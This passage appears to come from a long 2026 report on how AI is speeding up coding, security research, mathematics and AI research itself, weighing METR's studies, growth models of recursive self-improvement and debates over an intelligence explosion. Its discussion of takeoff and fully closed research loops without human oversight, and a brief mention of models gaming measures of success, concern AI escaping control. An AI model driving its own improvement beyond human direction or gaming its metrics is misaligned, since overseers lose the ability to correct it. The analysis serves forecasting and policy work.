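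Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. They started 110 million in September, roughly six times as many as in March. These figures imply that other pull requests also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. People are unlikely to have become almost twice as fast by hand in six months, so AI probably helped with many of those too. Visible traces of agents are rarer, and Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, found them on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests.

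Estimates of the rise in commits differ widely. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives 27.7 million public commits for a week in autumn 2025 and 57.8 million for a week in March 2026. Claude Code's share grew from 0.7% to 4.5%, which accounts for only 8% of the increase. In April, GitHub's chief operating officer compared 275 million commits a week with 1 billion in all of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That would be a 14-fold rise, but the two figures cannot have been counted the same way, because 27.7 million public commits a week already comes to 1.4 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* puts the rise at sixfold in a year.

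Developers' own reports changed much less at first. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, collected data from 121,000 of them in the three months to 1 February 2026, when programmers online were describing a transformation. The developers DX surveyed said AI saved them about four hours a week, almost the same as in spring 2025, according to ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI*.

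The average time saved has since risen. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, DX's report for the second quarter of 2026, gives it as more than six hours in one place and four to six in another. The median number of pull requests per engineer, weighted by complexity, rose 37% over four quarters. An earlier DX study, *AI productivity gains*, found a rise of just under 8% in unweighted pull requests over 16 months. DX attributed the small gain partly to coding taking up only about 14% of developers' time. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast coding would then raise output by only 16%.

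The 37% rise is well above that ceiling. AI may now help with other parts of the job, or developers may spend more of the week coding. But pull requests also nearly doubled in size, and wordier code could look like more complex work. Chen and Stratton found that firms produced more code without finishing significantly more tasks, which gives some reason to suspect that the 37% overstates the gain.

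Reock also emphasizes that developers spent about 58% of their time on new features instead of maintenance, up from 57% a year earlier, so the hours they saved had apparently not gone into new work. However, a team could release twice as many features without changing the share of time it spends on them.

Individual time savings may also fade. DX's *The AI efficiency plateau* reports that two thirds of the developers who reached the highest band, six or more hours saved a week, later reported saving less. Chance would explain some of that drop, because people are most likely to enter the top band in a quarter when their estimate happens to be high.

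### METR's count of discoveries

In August, METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) examined results rather than activity. Cunningham and Rush gathered every public data series they could find on security flaws, mathematics and algorithms. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, since AI can also help people who do not mention it.

Cunningham and Rush marked January 2026 as the point at which AI's effect might become visible and looked for a steeper slope afterwards. They judged this from the charts, without a statistical test, so the method can detect only large changes. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and they warn that errors probably remain despite their checks. They saw a sharp acceleration in security, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in algorithms.

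### Security flaws

The table shows how many vulnerabilities four software makers disclosed. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker could exploit. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly pace against 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
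| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The credits are a poor measure of AI's role. Of the 15 credits for cURL, 14 are based on the finder working for an AI security company, not on a stated method. Few disclosures from Microsoft and Firefox mention AI, though finders may leave it out. METR also suggests that fear of AI-assisted attackers may have led companies to spend more on traditional searches.

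Serious flaws also increased across METR's sources, though more slowly than minor ones, so trivial reports don't explain the whole rise in the totals. cURL disclosed two flaws above the lowest severity rating in all of 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026.

By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database held as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 total. If the two counts are comparable, the database added at least as many entries in the roughly three and a half months after early August as in the first seven months of the year. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

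Clubic also reports that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Since the number of recorded flaws has doubled, a steady share means the number exploited has doubled too. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, which METR cites, known exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months while recorded flaws rose 45%, so the ratio fell by about a quarter. The two sets of figures may differ because attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw and had caught up by November, or because they define the share differently.

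Large companies are fixing security flaws in their own code faster than before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Elsewhere there is a backlog. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Some of those reports were probably recent, but the fact that only 4% were fixed suggests that agents find flaws much faster than maintainers can deal with them.

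### Mathematics

Mathematicians are posting more papers. On arXiv, the website where they share their work before publication, new papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But the number of papers, like the number of code commits, measures activity more than discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from many fields in June and found that they contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before.

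Lists of open problems are a better measure, since mathematicians chose the problems before AI could solve them. When METR checked several such lists in August, it found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, one of them only in part. The best known was the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to it. On Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mathematicians had solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025, and three more results followed in the months after Green's last update. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration. Solutions to Paul Erdős's problems seemed to come faster in 2026, but the dates of the solutions are unreliable, and there was a similar apparent rise in 2024 that METR could not explain.

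METR considered the seven Millennium Prize Problems too few to show a trend. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been settled since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. AI then helped settle two more within eleven weeks, so the pace has changed, at least for the most famous problems.

On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The human contribution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the method and the agents did the enormous amount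 of work needed to carry it out, which is a smaller share than OpenAI's account gives them.

In either case, ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. At $3 an hour, the rate in the earlier Opus 5.5 example, that would cost about $2.6 million, more than the $1 million prize. OpenAI's actual costs may have been very different, but part of the acceleration in mathematics surely comes from companies spending far more on a single problem than anyone did before.

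The human contribution is clearer in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, having found it with Claude's help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the day after its release.

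An earlier Anthropic result on the hypothesis, which did not prove it, involved less guidance. A staff member who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. METR cautions that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

Alpöge also co-wrote a second Navier–Stokes proof that needs no outside force, with Buckmaster and a great deal of help from AI. One person therefore had a part in the Jacobian, Riemann and unforced Navier–Stokes results. This is remarkable evidence of what an expert at a leading laboratory can now do, but not of how much the typical mathematician has gained.

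### Algorithms and the NanoGPT speedrun

METR's third group of series, on algorithms, is the most directly relevant to a takeoff. It covers the time needed to train a small language model (NanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10), the strength of the chess program Stockfish, two measures of planning software, text compression, and the theoretical complexity of multiplying matrices.

Several of these had little chance of showing a change by August. One of the planning series has one release a year, most recently in 2025, and nobody had improved the compression record since October 2023. Stockfish is a fairer test, because every new version plays 20,000 games against the same older opponent on the same kind of machine. It has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, and that pace has not increased. On CIFAR-10, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the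 record time by 23%, not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

METR had studied the NanoGPT speedrun more closely in April. Contestants change the training code so that a small language model reaches a set level of accuracy on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, classified each record in two ways:

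- **Depth:** from shallow (such as upgrading a library) through moderate and deep to a breakthrough that others adopt widely.
- **Origin:** imported directly from existing work, adapted from it, or invented for the speedrun.

One breakthrough was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model during training, which the makers of much larger models later adopted. But shallow and moderate ideas together gave a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold overall. Because successive gains multiply, deeper ideas contributed only about 1.5-fold. When the ideas are grouped by origin instead, imported ones gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones threefold and invented ones 1.6-fold.

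Agents that could produce only modest ideas might therefore still speed up this kind of research a lot. But such ideas may be running out. Most of the first 20 records came from catching up with published research, and one, Muon, was an invention, whereas a third of the later records were inventions.

By April the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human partner. All four were shallow or moderate, but so were most recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. Nobody disclosed how much computing power the agents used, how closely people directed them or how many attempts failed.

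The speedrun moved faster from September 2025, after eight months with little progress. METR thinks unacknowledged help from AI could have contributed, but the record does not show whether it did.

In later tests, agents worked alone on a related contest in which they could change little except the training method and its settings. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost about $38,000 even at October's price for the older H100. METR had estimated from interviews that the human labour behind a 2% gain in the main speedrun cost roughly $5,000, excluding the cost of people's own experiments.

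The human record had fallen from 2,990 to 2,600 by the time of Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models. The best model, Fable 5, reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Newer models were clearly better at this research, but the best people, who may have used agents themselves, were still ahead.

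### Why answers that a computer can check come first

METR offers several explanations for the uneven results, including heavy spending on finding security flaws with AI and the possibility that models are better suited to some problems than others. In the fields that moved first, wrong answers are also easy to reject, because a proof checker can test a proof and running an attack on a program shows whether it works.

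Unreliable agents are useful when their work is easy to check. If an agent solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one solution, and a computer can discard the failures. A person who spent an hour judging each attempt would need about five working years. In practice the benefit of repeated attempts is smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

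Some AI research, such as the speedrun, can be checked in this way. But progress on the speedrun has not clearly accelerated since January, so checkability alone is not enough to speed up research. Testing a training method requires an experiment, which takes far more resources than checking most proofs, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Secrecy may explain part of the difference. A laboratory has good reason to announce a famous proof but keep a better training method secret. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. Flat public records are therefore weak evidence that progress inside the laboratories is also flat.

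When companies announce an improvement to one part of a model's development, it can speed up the whole process by much less. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, those figures imply that the calculation had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

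## Summer 2026: would a speed-up in AI research feed itself?

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so when it shortened Gemini's training by 1%, an AI system was helping to build its own successor. This kind of feedback had begun by 2026, but economists and AI researchers disagreed about whether it was strong enough to keep speeding up progress. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They urged governments to act.

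### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to describe research, in which effort produces ideas and each idea makes the next one harder to find. For AI it works like this:

1. A laboratory's research effort, R, combines labour with experiment compute. The labour comes from people and from AI agents.
2. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, A. When A doubles, the laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
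3. Better algorithms also make models more capable, so the agents supply more or better labour, and R rises.
4. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in A takes more effort.

The growth rate of A is then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ describes how much faster improvements arrive when effort increases, and β describes how quickly they get harder to find. Without the AI labour, this is Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from that model. Ideas get harder to find in most industries. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the productivity of chip research fell about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers needed far more researchers to maintain the same pace of improvement.

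The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1, the laboratory has to double its effort every time A doubles just to keep A growing at the same rate. If the return is higher, a smaller increase is enough. The feedback sustains itself when better algorithms bring in more extra effort than the laboratory needs. If s is the percentage by which R rises when A rises by 1%, the condition is:

(λ/β) × s > 1

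When the product is below 1, the growth rate of A falls over time unless effort also rises for another reason, such as a bigger budget. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered the case of fully automated research. If AI does all the labour and nothing else is scarce, s is about 1, so the outcome depends on whether the return to research is above 1.

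### The same returns with and without a compute limit

If λ is 1 and β is two thirds, the return to research is 1.5. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the laboratory then needs 59% more research effort to keep A growing at the same rate, because 2 to the power 2/3 is 1.59.

In the simplest case, labour is the only input and AI does all of it. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much AI labour, so every doubling of A doubles research effort. The laboratory needed only 59% more effort to keep its growth rate constant, so the growth rate rises by 26% with each doubling.

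Research may also need experiment compute, and the laboratory may be unable to get any more of it. In that case, by Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research effort is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, so doubling AI labour raises it by only 46%. This is less than the 59% needed to keep the growth rate constant, so the rate falls by 8% with every doubling. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

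| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Labour alone | Fixed experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.5 months | 13.0 months |
| 3rd | 7.6 months | 14.1 months |
| 4th | 6.0 months | 15.3 months |
| 5th | 4.8 months | 16.6 months |

AI does all of the research labour in both columns. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent an explosion even then, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

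In this example, though, the laboratory could avoid the slowdown with 20% more experiment compute per doubling, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The example also ignores that better algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need. Compute is a much more serious limit if AI labour cannot replace experiments at all, because extra AI researchers would then just wait for chips.

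Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, they replace each other easily. In another, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, research needs both in nearly fixed proportions. So we still don't know whether extra labour could make up for limited compute, which is the most important fact about the bottleneck.

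With labour alone, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each pass through the feedback loop would have to shrink towards zero. Laboratories need time to train and test each model. Progress could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, which would be dramatic enough for most practical purposes.

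### What the economists estimated

Nine economists published the paper in July and revised it in September. They measure capability with the ECI. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration depends on the product of three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes with each ECI point, and the number of ECI points that better algorithms bring.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year, as had staff and experiment compute. From Epoch AI's data they estimate, in effect, that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. For a speed-up to feed itself with a return of 1, those 4.5 points have to double the laboratory's research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

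Nobody has measured how much effort each point adds, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under half instead of doubling it. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

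Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but it seems to be getting stronger and might soon be strong enough. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the estimates as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who wrote the note, had looked at several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

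The 9% figure is probably too high, even if the staff judged their own output correctly, because research also depends on compute. If Greenblatt's exponent is right, a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

But the average also hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the gain over the last eight was twofold, each would have added 9%.

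The return to research is just as uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. One estimate of the efficiency gains across all of model development is tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point. The staff's fourfold estimate would then be above the threshold, but Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, or about 6% a point, would still be slightly below it.

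Research inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a laboratory's effort has risen that quickly without a matching speed-up in algorithmic progress, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher. Their verdict therefore looks right for the period up to mid-2026, but it is weak evidence of how close the laboratories are to the threshold now.

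### Why an acceleration could be temporary or narrow

A loop that passes the test today may fail it later. For example, if AI can improve only one of two equally expensive training processes, Amdahl's law means the total cost can fall by no more than half. Other improvements have a ceiling. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easiest to check, after which further progress depends on improving the rest.

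Algorithms and training compute may also depend on each other. Evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop raising capability without more training compute, so automated research would run out of useful improvements to find until the laboratory bought more chips. However, researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because they expected models to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they might look for different ones.

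An acceleration could also stay within AI research. A model that gets much better at optimising algorithms might barely improve at work whose quality is hard to check. The feedback depends only on research skills, so progress on algorithms could accelerate sharply while the economy hardly changed. Models might later improve at other work too, for example if automated researchers found a way for them to learn from much less data.

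Another feedback loop works in the opposite direction and adds to the acceleration. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. The estimates leave this loop out because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. But a software loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself could do so in combination with this one. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth makes this more than a theoretical possibility, although investors still finance much of the laboratories' spending.

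### From a 1.6-fold uplift to progress 1.2 times as fast

Whether progress will keep accelerating is a separate question from how fast it is now. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that at the start of April, AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as working 1.6 times faster would, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. He expected the engineers to give much larger answers, perhaps 3 to 20 times, if asked how much longer their current work would take without AI.

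Redwood Research sets out the two steps needed to turn such an uplift into a rate of AI progress:

1. With experiment compute fixed, research on algorithms goes 1.6^0.55 = 1.3 times as fast.
2. Algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. Progress as a whole is therefore 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 = 1.2 times as fast.

Todd gives the same result. Greenblatt's own range was slightly lower, at 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is only part of research labour.

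The calculation depends on several assumptions. The 1.6 is a judgement by a well-informed outsider, though Todd reports that the AI Futures team had a similar estimate. The exponent of 0.55 is also a judgement, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows what each exponent would imply.

| Exponent on labour | Progress with a 1.6-fold uplift | Progress with a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
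|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 times | 1.34 times | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.20 times | 1.76 times | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.26 times | 2.09 times | 3.7-fold |

The exponent matters little when the uplift is small, but a great deal when judging how close a laboratory is to doubling its pace. Anthropic said that doubling its pace would take about ten times the gain its staff reported. That implies an uplift of around 40-fold, more than even the most pessimistic exponent requires. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that figure. In the AI Futures Project's model, doubling would take an uplift of about eightfold.

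Another assumption is that the uplift is like making everyone work faster. Hiring 1.6 times as many people would help less, since some research steps have to wait for others. Agents that run in parallel may resemble extra staff more than faster staff, in which case even 1.2 is too high.

Finally, the formula gives the pace at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns. If the uplift stayed at 1.6 while ideas kept getting harder to find, the pace would gradually fall back towards its old level, so a takeoff would need the uplift to keep growing. Todd reports that in the AI Futures Project's default model, takeoff comes about two years after AI progress reaches this point.

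### No explosion in the data

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the case behind Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research. Each further gain in capability speeds up research by less, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. There was also no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

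Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the economists' model, but by the economists' own figures the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The difference may come mostly from differing estimates of how much AI was helping. If the gain over those 16 ECI points was 1.6-fold instead of fourfold, the loop would have to be about five times stronger, or nearly ten times stronger if Greenblatt's exponent also applies. Naam may have used other inputs, but his range is reasonable if one accepts Greenblatt's estimate of the uplift.

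The evidence from released models supports Naam's claim about acceleration, since it showed one step up at Anthropic and no clear change of slope afterwards. But METR's November assessment, which drew on unreleased models, found that Anthropic had sped up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also describes, agree that AI progress has accelerated. They share Naam's doubts for a different reason: each unit of progress has cost more than the last. If rising budgets produced the acceleration, it would end when budgets stopped rising.

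Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, as it does in the labour-only example, where each improvement is harder to find than the last. Naam's argument holds only if returns diminish faster than AI adds effort, which depends on the same uncertain numbers.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a more specific reason to expect this. They compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. At first the robot picks many apples. After that, adding robots achieves little until someone builds a taller one. If this comparison holds, a burst of AI discoveries would be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, although each new generation of models might be able to make slightly harder discoveries.

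In October, Naam extended the argument to "swarms" of agents working in parallel, and doubted that these would bring dramatic gains too (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is the obvious counterexample, but it is better evidence about problems whose solutions a computer can check than about research in general.

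The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case against waiting for the data in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He changed his mind because AI had gone from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous problems within about three years. He argues that AI research has the same features that let AI advance so fast in mathematics, including plenty of easy gains for a system with enormous persistence and broad knowledge. Once AI matches the best researchers, he expects progress to speed up radically, because models already work about ten times as fast as people.

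This is a good reply to anyone who extrapolates from the average strength of the loop so far. If AI suddenly became able to do the parts of research that now hold people back, each ECI point could add much more research effort. But Patel's comparison does not remove the limit on computing power. An AI experiment can need a thousand chips for a week, which a mathematical proof rarely does, and researchers who think ten times faster still have to wait for their experiments. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

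### Delegation, automation and progress

Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of its research work prompted a different objection from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. In a note posted under the name aisnakeoil, he listed six things that people were treating as one, though each can happen without the next: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

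Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. According to Narayanan, these teams release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms is consistent with this. Narayanan expects a similar outcome if Claude's share of research approaches 100%.

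An AI laboratory benefits immediately from a training method that cuts the cost of a model by a tenth, whereas a new feature in most software is worth little until customers want it, and they may already have all the features they need. Gains in AI research therefore have fewer ways to be lost between the work and the result, and the precedent may be too pessimistic. It is still the closest large example of AI taking over a technical task, and it supports Narayanan's warning against inferring faster progress from the share of work AI does.

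Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. Researchers can also see their own output immediately, but it may take years to tell which work mattered, so they end up pursuing output.

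In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research has unusually good measures of success. A laboratory can test how well a new model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Methods that do well on one measure are often useful elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. Patel also quotes Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. Wu's point applies less to predicting text, which researchers have measured in the same way for years, than to judgement or taste. Even there, AI researchers usually find out whether they were right sooner than other scientists do, because the next model arrives within months.

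Narayanan's last argument is that people can hand AI any task they can specify clearly, but someone still has to do the work between tasks, which nobody has managed to specify. He therefore expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI carries out every defined task.

Such a bottleneck would be more likely to prevent an explosion than to prevent a large speed-up. If the leftover work originally took 5% of researchers' time and AI did everything else almost instantly, the labour uplift could be about 20-fold under Amdahl's law. By Greenblatt's formula, AI progress would then be nearly four times as fast as before. So even if Narayanan is right about the bottleneck, the consequences could be enormous, unless the leftover work takes up a much larger share of researchers' time.

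He welcomes the bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to oversee what AI is doing. He thinks regulators would do better to target fully closed loops than to limit computing power. OpenAI took a similar position in a statement he quotes, which said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that companies should not pursue it until they could do so safely.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but he is not losing sleep over it because, he says, the bottlenecks are outside the system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

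Data is another possible bottleneck, but believers have a more direct answer to this one. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared how much newer data and newer model designs had improved pretraining since 2019. Data contributed more, but most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers do that work, and automated researchers could presumably do it too. The study used public datasets, so it is weaker evidence about the expert-written tasks that laboratories buy for later stages of training.

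### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what improves itself in recursive self-improvement. A group of AI agents that resembles a research team usually consists of copies of one trained model. Salvaggio therefore expects the agents to converge on the same choices, and compares a closed loop of them to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which amplifies sound until it becomes noise. To avoid this, the system needs a source of variety and a signal for when to change direction.

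People do this work now. To automate it, a laboratory needs a signal that can replace their judgement, and a signal that works for one part of the system may be useless for another. For example, a test can show whether code runs, but not whether the experiment was worth doing. "Self-improvement" therefore means replacing human judgement separately in each part of the system, and each replacement is only as good as its signal.

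As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors then graded their work. The agents handled the engineering but, in Salvaggio's words, "failed spectacularly" at the rest. They did not use feedback well and kept following approaches that had obviously failed.

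The comparison with a microphone leaves out experiments. An agent that trains a small model and measures the model's errors gets information that neither it nor its copies supplied. It may still ask a bad question next, but it can at least discover that an idea was wrong. Laboratories can also give agents different instructions and sources, or combine models from several companies.

The growth equation also works without a self, as long as better AI adds enough research effort. People can continue to provide the variety and direction. Salvaggio's argument is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people, than against a takeoff that people still direct. The NanoGPT contest suggests that agents without original ideas could be valuable in such a takeoff, but variety becomes more important as the easy ideas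 run out.

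## November 2026: an outside assessment finds progress at Anthropic about twice as fast

On 5 November METR published an assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal records. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The summer's argument about feedback had relied on public benchmark scores and guesses about how much AI was helping researchers. No earlier study had such direct evidence on whether a takeoff had begun, but outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence.

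### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

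Bot Mutiny also describes what could have affected METR's independence. METR took no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR alone decided its conclusions, though Anthropic could influence what it saw and published.

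### The estimate and its range

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| AECI, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
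| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers error in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Anthropic's newest models solve most of the tasks in its benchmarks, so their scores depend heavily on how much harder the few remaining tasks are, which nobody knows exactly. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The AECI data alone are therefore consistent with anything from a barely noticeable acceleration to a nearly threefold one.

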